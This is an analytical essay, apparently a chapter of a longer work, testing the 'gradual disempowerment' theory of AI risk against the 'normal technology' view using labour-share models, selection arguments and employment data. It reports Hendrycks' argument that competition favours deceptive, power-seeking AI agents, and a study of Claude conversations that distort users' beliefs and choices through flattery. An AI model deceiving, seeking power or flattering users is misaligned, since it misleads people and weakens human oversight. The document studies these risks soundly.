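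Freitas Groff (2023) used reference classes to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes and how he combined them. They vary more than 1,600-fold, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the method cannot justify a particular number. His estimates of how much of what people now control would pass to AI varied only twelvefold, from 5 to 60 per cent. The narrower range may merely reflect which classes he included. Still, history may be a better guide to loss of influence than to extinction, though Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss it for both.

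If qualitative insight is allowed, structural-risk theorists may use it too, including their main historical claim that institutions tend to treat people better when they need or fear them. Research on voting rights supports this claim fairly well, but research on oil supports it weakly at best. This evidence is enough to justify studying and preparing for the danger, which by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standards needs less proof than a ban.

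These historical cases cannot show whether the loss of power would be permanent. In all of them, those who lost power lost it to other people, who still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. That need gave later generations a way to win some power back, and history contains no case in which it disappeared altogether.

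## What economic models and selection arguments can show

No economy in history could do without people, but an economist can model one that could. An economic model consists of assumptions, usually written as equations, and the conclusions that follow from them. If the mathematics is right, anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusions, but the mathematics cannot establish whether the assumptions describe the real world.

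A model can still refute the claim that something is impossible. For example, one consistent model in which workers lose importance while their wages rise is enough to show that this can happen, which many people would deny. It does not show that this will happen.

### A simple model of labour's share

Suppose an economy produces its output, *Y*, from two inputs: AI capital, *K* (chips, data centres and the models that run on them), and human labour, *L*. Economists often describe production with the formula

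*Y* = [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]^(1/*r*).

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of AI capital in production, and *r* describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). An elasticity of 2 means that if AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 2 per cent more AI per worker, so AI takes a larger part of their budgets. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 0.5 per cent more, so AI takes a smaller part, and with an elasticity of 1 its part stays the same.

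If competition makes firms pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, labour's share of all income is

(1 − *a*)*L*ʳ / [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ].

Let *a* be 0.4 and *L* be 1. When *K* is also 1, output is 1 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, whatever the elasticity. Now let *K* grow to 100.

With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and the square root of 100 is 10, so output is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)² = 4.6², or about 21. Labour's share falls to 0.6/4.6, about 13 per cent, but workers' total pay rises from 0.6 to about 2.76, a 4.6-fold increase in the wage. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, output is 1/(0.004 + 0.6), or about 1.66, and labour's share rises to 0.6/0.604, just over 99 per cent.

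| Elasticity | Output when *K* = 100 | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times the start | 2.7 times the start | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times the start | 6.3 times the start | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times the start | 4.6 times the start | 13% |

Workers are better off in every row, even the bottom one, where most of the economy's income goes to the owners of machines. The structural-risk theorists are therefore right that rising wages do not show that people are keeping their economic weight. But with a different *r*, the same formula gives labour nearly all the income, so whether labour's share rises or falls depends on the value of *r*, which has to be measured.

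In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that the fall in labour's share of output has already helped workers. They estimate that it accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in US wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut labour's share. The mechanism is sound, but the estimate is fragile because it depends on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, with an elasticity of 1, the wage is proportional to λ*k*^(1 − λ), where λ is labour's share and *k* is the capital available per hour of work. If λ is 0.6, lowering it raises the wage only when the natural logarithm of *k* is above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Suppose there is $150 of capital per hour of work. With *k* in dollars, the logarithm is about 5, so more automation raises wages, but with *k* in thousands of dollars it is about −1.9,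 so more automation lowers them. A finding about real wages should not depend on this choice. It does here because the calculation holds overall productivity fixed while the share changes, and what counts as fixed productivity depends on the units.

In the two-input formula, more AI never lowers wages, even if AI and people are perfect substitutes, but it can when there is a third input. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) adds ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. More AI then lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only if that elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, people would have less economic weight but earn more.

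### What the estimates measure

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review that favours 0.3 and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Autor and Kausik cite a wider range, from 0.5 to 1.5, and estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. If AI resembles earlier capital, accumulating more of it should raise labour's share of income.

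Computers fit this pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, because computing became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for it. If AI follows the same path, its owners may earn a surprisingly small share of the economy's income.

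However, *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that such estimates concern traditional capital. More lorries make drivers more valuable because each lorry needs a driver, but self-driving lorries make them less valuable. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes closer to AI by estimating how easily AI companies can replace researchers' thinking with computing power. It calculates this in two reasonable ways. Using raw computing power gives 2.58, which means substitution is easy. Using the number of cutting-edge experiments that a company can afford gives about −0.10, which is effectively zero and means no substitution.

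According to Autor and Kausik, labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, but with an elasticity below 1, adding capital alone should have raised it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that falling shares in many rich countries led economists away from the older assumption that the elasticity is exactly 1, which would have kept the shares constant. Trade, weaker unions and firms with more market power may explain part of the fall. Automation may also have contributed. The formula keeps *a* fixed while *K* grows, but *a* also changes when a machine takes over a job that only people could do.

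### Models written for advanced AI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks, some of which need far more computing than others. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. At first this helps workers, who concentrate on what machines cannot do. Their work becomes more valuable because the rest of the work is cheap. But if machines can do nearly everything, too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Some must then do the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for that work.

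In their model, that point arrives when the automated fraction of tasks reaches

(*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*).

With ten times as much capital as labour, this is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, whatever the elasticity. This qualifies the lesson of the simpler model, because the result now depends on which tasks machines can do and how fast capital accumulates. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise more than sixfold until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent. A government that watched only wages would see them rise until shortly before the collapse, so it would have little warning unless it also tracked the growing fraction of tasks that machines can do.

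Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- Each year, machines learn to do 1 per cent of the tasks that still need people, and such tasks never run out. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep pace.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
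- A burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

The periods of 5 and 20 years are inputs to the model, taken from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Small additions to the model can also reverse its results. When Korinek and Suh add a natural resource that is in fixed supply and receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in the first and most reassuring future.

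The fourth future is the most interesting for this dispute because wages fall and then recover on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite it as a case where waiting would be right, but Kulveit and colleagues could ask what happens politically in the years when most workers aren't needed. The model can't be used to answer that question because it doesn't include politics.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead and assumes that AI can do all valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. Labour's share of income then approaches zero, but wages do not, because computing power still costs something and a worker can earn up to what it would cost to replace her with a machine. Average wages stay above their level before advanced AI. People in this economy would be comfortable but almost irrelevant to production, as in the milder version of gradual disempowerment.

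Restrepo's result depends on the assumption that computing can do all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps his framework but supposes that at least one essential physical task is beyond any amount of computing, so human labour remains necessary. The two models share the same economics and differ on whether machines will ever be able to do certain physical work.

Even if machines could do everything, customers might still want people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which a consumer's satisfaction is

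10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

In one model, machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction and human performances at most one. Someone who already has plenty of machine-made goods gains almost nothing from another, so she spends nearly all her money on concerts, and labour's share of income approaches 100 per cent. Forethought doubts that this will happen. It points out that natural beaches will also stay scarce, so people will spend money on them as well as on concerts. In a war or a lawsuit, each side wants more machines than its opponent, however many it already has. And listening to a human musician takes time that the listener could spend on something better. These objections are fairly persuasive, but they depend on guesses about the tastes of people much richer than anyone alive.

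### Bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti give the strongest economic case for slow change. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so that being extremely good at one task helps little if the others limit output. If a sector accounts for a share *s* of the economy and AI makes it infinitely productive, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Work that people could do remotely on a computer may account for a third. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and more than threefold if it is 0.75.

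They also simulate the future, using US data since 1950. If AI continues past patterns, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with steady growth. They run three versions, which differ in whether machines can eventually do the last few per cent of tasks. In the long run, the owners of capital receive all income in one version, none in another and about 36 per cent in the third. Yet the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

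Both sides can use this result. If it is right, societies have decades to prepare, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a government that waited for growth figures to show which future was coming would wait until about 2100.

The forecast is only as reliable as its inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". On those figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation lowers that minimum to 0.1. In another simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, but the result also shows how much the forecast depends on which past industry AI resembles.

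Checking what AI does could be one lasting bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that consists of human oversight will limit growth. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people's jobs will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. This would be fortunate, because the same work would keep people employed and in control of AI.

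However, a high labour share might not keep *most* people in charge. In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, a shrinking number of star workers earn ever higher wages while automation devalues everyone else's work. A country could then have a high labour share and still need very few of its citizens. Bottlenecks may also protect less well against sudden harm than against slow change. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

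### From income to influence

Gradual disempowerment is a theory about power, but these models are about income. In Korinek and Suh's main model, one representative household owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, the household receives its income as profit instead. The model does not include voting, strikes or the use of police against protesters.

The output that would be lost if people stopped working is a better measure of how much an economy depends on its workers than labour's share, and it is what gives a strike its force. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a total strike at the start would cut output from 1 to 0.4², or 0.16, a loss of 84 per cent. When *K* has reached 100, it would cut output from 21 to 16, a loss of about 24 per cent. The threat is much weaker than before, but the loss is still nearly twice labour's 13 per cent share. With an elasticity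 of 1 or less, a total strike stops all production however much AI there is. Kulveit and colleagues' claim about strikes therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1 or machines can do every essential task.

Tax revenue is another possible link. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on the use of AI and borrow a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the maximum share of national income that a government can raise by taxing labour. If *s* is labour's share of national income and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work in response to tax, the maximum is *s*/(1 + ε*s*). With ε set to 1 for illustration, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 13 per cent lowers the maximum from 37.5 per cent of national income to about 11.5. The formula models the change in where revenue comes from. The three authors then assert, by analogy with oil states, that a government which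 no longer depends on its workers' taxes will stop serving them, but the evidence from oil states is weak.

Economists who worry about the political effects mostly mention them in passing. Autor and Kausik warn that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital, but they cite Norway, which saves its oil profits in a public fund, as a counterexample. Forethought expects a falling labour share to concentrate influence over the future and make inheritance more important. These conjectures are sensible, but economists can also model political power, as Acemoglu and Robinson do in their theory of the franchise. In that theory, people's power comes from their ability to revolt, not from their share of income. Nobody seems to have combined such a theory with a model of the falling labour share, so the economics makes a loss of economic weight plausible but provides little evidence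 about whether a loss of political influence would follow.

### Selection among firms and states

Structural-risk theorists' second theoretical argument concerns competition. Natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that some of the differences affect how well they do (differential success), and that successful traits persist or are copied (retention). It doesn't require genes, so it can also act on firms. Suppose accountancy firms differ in how many decisions they leave to AI. The firms that leave more to AI charge less and win clients. They keep working that way as they grow, and their rivals imitate them. After some years, people check far fewer accounts, although no firm intended that result.

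Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to AI systems. He argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because selfish agents tend to do better than those that make sacrifices for another species. He suggests countering this pressure by carefully designing AI systems' motives, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

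Selection favours the traits that succeed in a particular environment, and selfishness need not be one of them. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and people who buy AI systems may likewise prefer the obedient ones. Hendrycks can answer that a company under pressure also wants a system that acts quickly without asking permission, and that a buyer may be unable to tell an obedient system from a deceptive one. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes only that firms and governments that rely less on people do better than those that rely on them more, so it applies even if AI systems are not selfish.

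MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe make that argument for governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They contend that rivalry between states constrains how a state organises itself at home as well as how it behaves abroad, and that new technology can change which kinds of organisation are competitive. If mass armies and skilled workers once favoured states that treated their people well, AI might favour states that do not need their people. A humane government might then have to choose between its principles and its security.

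The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives this reasoning a precise form. Let *z* be the percentage of decisions that a firm leaves to AI, and *w* its success, meaning the factor by which its business grows. If firms do not change their own practices, the average of *z* across all business changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is average success and the covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if firms with a high *z* tend to grow faster. Suppose half of all firms leave 20 per cent of decisions to AI and do not grow, while the other half leave 80 per cent and grow by half. The average of *z* starts at 50 and average success is 1.25. The covariance is 7.5, and 7.5/1.25 is 6, so the average rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

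Firms do change their practices, so the full equation has a second term, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*, which is the average change within firms, weighted by their success. If a new law led every firm to return 6 percentage points of its decisions to people, this term would be −6 and would cancel the effect of selection. Competition can therefore push steadily in one direction without moving the average that way.

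The Price equation is true by definition, just as a bank balance changes by deposits minus withdrawals, so it cannot show that people will lose influence. To learn anything about AI from it, researchers would have to measure how much each firm delegates to AI, how fast each one grows and how firms change their own practices. They would also have to show that delegation causes growth, because a well-run firm might adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons. And they would have to show that delegation reduces people's influence, which it need not do if people can easily take the decisions back. Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues provide such measurements. Selection arguments show that a pressure could exist, but not how strong it is or even which way it pushes in a given industry.

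### How races to the bottom ended

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can reward carelessness, and say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common. They cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories, and early aviation. In each industry, firms could cut costs by endangering passengers, customers or workers, who could seldom judge the risk for themselves. Each race ended when regulation made the firms bear the cost of the harm. Inspectors can check how a firm works, courts can make it pay for injuries, and labels can show buyers what they are getting.

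In terms of the Price equation, such rules change which firms grow. They show that competitive pressure need not win, but they are weaker evidence that regulation comes in time. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 it had to pass a much stronger one. A list of races that regulators ended also leaves out any they failed to end.

Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car industry, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Uber and Cruise. They believe that safety was a cause of success, not just correlated with it. They also consider Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as test drivers. Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations when they wrote in 2025, but they could not yet say how much its attitude to safety would hurt it.

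Four companies are a small sample, and the outcome for one of them was still open. But Cruise's loss of its licence shows that pressure for safety came from officials as well as customers. Several federal and local authorities had set standards and collected evidence while keeping the power to revoke a licence. That supports the two authors' case for light regulation backed by a credible threat.

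But the Waymo example is about accidents. Waymo won by being careful, and its taxis have no drivers, so competition rewarded both safety and the replacement of people. A market that favors reliable AI would protect passengers very well but do nothing to preserve drivers' bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the danger of errors to act as a natural check on handing over too much control. If so, that check will weaken as errors become rarer.

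### Rival states and weakened regulators

No authority regulates governments the way governments regulate firms that cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that states have less reason to race than firms do. If a country lets its hospitals use dangerous AI, most of the victims will be its own citizens. They compare this with nuclear energy, where states raced to build weapons but not power stations, whose accidents happen at home. In many countries, public opposition also held nuclear power back. They also saw no sign in 2025 that rivalry between the United States and China had caused a careless rush to *use* AI, as opposed to a race to build better models.

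The comparison works for accidents in a country whose government fears angry voters. Gradual disempowerment would also happen at home, but it could weaken those voters. A ruler who gained a stronger economy and a more obedient police force might not see the citizens' loss of influence as a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because much of it is secret and it works differently. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it leaves out the kind of competition that matters most to MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe.

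Selection among states may still be weaker than the theory suggests. A market can eliminate hundreds of firms in a year, whereas conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists. States with very different institutions have survived side by side for decades, so a country may be able to keep people in its ministries and courts even if that is somewhat less efficient. How much efficiency it could give up depends on how large an advantage AI gives to countries that use it without restraint, and nobody has measured that either.

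Regulators could also lose power at home. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two ways this might happen. A company might become so large that its failure would bring down much of society, which is one reason they want to prevent concentration. Or firms might adopt AI so quickly that regulators could act only when it was too late, so they propose to monitor the rate of adoption closely. Kulveit and colleagues add a third, in which the state comes to depend on the firms it regulates. California lost very little when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. A government that drew half its revenue from three AI companies and ran its tax office on their software would find it far harder to suspend one of them.

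## Whether present observations can tell the two views apart

Economic models and selection arguments are about what AI might do to people's influence, but researchers can also look at what AI has done in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and most findings so far fit both about equally well.

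### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for the first view, and a ratio of 0.1 is equally strong evidence against it. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation gives little reason to prefer either view.

Suppose someone gives the structural view a 10 per cent chance of being right and the normal-technology view the other 90 per cent. She then learns that employment is stable. The normal-technology authors expect slow change, so she thinks stable employment had a probability of 0.95 if they are right. Structural-risk theorists also expect the early years to go well, so she puts the probability at 0.90 if they are right. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and her new estimate for the structural view is

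(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.09/0.945 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Stable employment has lowered her estimate by only half a percentage point. Unstable employment would have raised it to 18 per cent, because she considered that outcome twice as likely on the structural view (a probability of 0.10) as on the normal-technology view (0.05).

Ten calm years should lower her estimate by less than ten independent observations would, because one calm year makes the next more likely. If employment is stable this year because AI cannot yet do most jobs, it will probably be stable next year for the same reason, whichever view is right. If the years were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6, and her estimate would fall to 6 per cent.

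### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed recent evidence on jobs comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much language models could do or speed up the tasks involved.

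Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

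Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Most of the decline came in occupations where people ask AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help them do the task themselves. Base pay did not diverge in the same way, but that does little to address structural-risk theorists' concerns, since wages can stay steady while labour's share of income falls.

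Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They found a difference of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, but AI may also hurt graduates in particular because it is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

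Other economists have proposed different causes. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, blames the steep rise in interest rates. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are also the ones people can most easily do from home. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer both fairly well. Allowing for interest rates left the 18-point difference almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Allowing for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, reduced the difference only to 15 points.

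*You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern in government records. Hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI, and their employment there fell by 12 per cent over the next ten quarters. Very few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Either some employers stopped hiring because they expected to do so later, or something other than AI caused at least the early part of the fall.

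### France, Canada and Sweden

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

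The French figures are open to Lambert and Schindler's objection too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring for office jobs, and adds that the jobs people can do remotely are also the easiest to automate.

Statistics Canada reached the more reassuring conclusion that there was little evidence AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, which had also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). In an earlier study for the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the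 pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, Sweden, 2026) attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. But in AI-related fields, it reports that young people were finding it harder to get work while employment among older workers rose.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted stable total employment. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that rapid, widespread job losses of the kind Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had warned about were unlikely. They did not predict the gap for young workers, but their view does not rule it out, since earlier technologies also took over some kinds of work before others.

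Kulveit and colleagues did not predict the gap either, but they expected firms to stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to take over, and a firm that stops hiring beginners is doing roughly that. If the gap lasts, fewer experienced people will be able to check an AI system's work in the 2030s. The gap may therefore be slightly more likely on the structural view. If its probability is 0.5 on that view and 0.4 on the normal-technology view, a reader who gave the structural view a 10 per cent chance of being right would raise that to about 12 per cent, and only on the assumption that AI caused the gap.

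### How much people use AI

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite survey evidence that nearly half of American workers use AI. France's central bank surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The share rose from 64 per cent among the smallest of these firms to 83 per cent among those with at least 1,000 employees. But the firms used it mainly in support functions, and only 31 per cent of the firms using it had seen any gain in productivity.

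These figures are weaker evidence than they appear against the expectation that AI will spread as slowly as electricity spread through American factories. A firm counts as an AI user if a few of its employees draft emails with a chatbot, whereas the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity did. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still described firms' adoption as modest, and gave that as one reason why nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

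Hours of use are a better measure. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They would expect such wide but shallow use at this stage. The share of hours has probably grown since then, and if it reached a third within a few years, their forecast that AI will take decades to spread through the economy would be hard to defend.

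Structural-risk theorists need a measure other than hours of use, because hours do not show whether people or AI systems are making the decisions. An architect might work with an AI system all day and still make every important choice herself, while a benefits office might use one for only a second per claim but let it make every decision.

Firms' expectations don't separate the views either. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Yet the Banque de France (2026) analysed a survey of euro-area firms and found that manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. A firm that is doing well may both buy more AI and hire more people, so this result does not show that AI creates jobs.

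### What people hand over in conversation

Influence is harder to measure than employment. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is the largest attempt so far to measure something close to influence. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic. The four analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025.

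A small version of Claude first filtered out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm:

- Reality distortion, where the AI might lead someone to believe something false, for example by confirming that the government is spying on him.
- Value judgment distortion, where someone lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
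- Action distortion, where someone leaves an important personal choice to the AI, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

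The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, someone had apparently adopted a false belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018 per cent, people had acted on the AI's advice in ways that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people seldom return to a conversation to report how things turned out.

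The rates could also be too high, because when harm is this rare, even a few mistakes by the rating model can inflate them substantially. If it wrongly rated 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the reported figure for reality distortion. The researchers checked the model against human raters, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. They warn against treating the rates as precise, and the results may not apply to other companies' models.

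The paper measures *situational* disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense if, within their circumstances, they have false beliefs, make judgments that are not true to their values or act against those values. By this definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts as he thinks right. Gradual disempowerment is *structural* and more permanent. It reduces what people can do, however clearly they think. A citizen could understand that her government no longer needed her and still be unable to change that.

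The researchers suggest that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If what the first group produces reflects the AI's values more than their own, much of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone. A week of conversations cannot test this hypothesis.

Another finding, that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, bears more directly on the structural argument. It suggests that a company that trained its models simply to please people might make the problem worse, much as websites that compete for attention produce clickbait. Conversations with this potential for harm also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated, though the researchers could not tell whether the model, its users or the kind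 of people who leave ratings had changed.

The same paper contains some evidence that this is not inevitable. The researchers had a version of Claude write 3,600 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Competition for approval could push companies in a harmful direction, but their training methods also affect the result.

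Kulveit and colleagues would expect people to hand over judgments willingly and to like the result. Narayanan and Kapoor would not be surprised either. Their 2025 guide cites the harm done by flattering chatbots as an example of the unpredictable social effects that powerful technologies tend to have. Neither group predicted a rate, so 1 in 1,300 can't be called higher or lower than either theory implies.

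### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

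The statement is evidence of what experts think, but it adds no observation of what AI is doing. Most signatories had read the same studies, so 200 signatures are much weaker evidence than 200 independent findings. Brynjolfsson organised the statement and, a month later, reported that he could find no widespread job losses. The two are consistent because he evidently does not regard the absence of such losses today as a good guide to the next ten years, which seems right given the likelihood ratio.

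In the announcement, Korinek made an argument close to the structural-risk theorists'. Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, he said, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". However, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for reasons that citizens could accept, not for certainty, and they too want governments to build institutions early. They would dispute his claim that societies may have only a few years.

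The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, replied that companies are already steering AI, because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work. The statement is too vague to settle their disagreement. It proposes no restrictions, and someone could sign it to support retraining schemes or a licensing system.

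### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor do not count technical breakthroughs as evidence against their view. This fits their expectation that institutions will slow AI down, but it means the evidence most people watch cannot be used to test that view. They have conceded that they would be wrong if companies deployed strong AGI within a decade, but a government would want a test it could use sooner.

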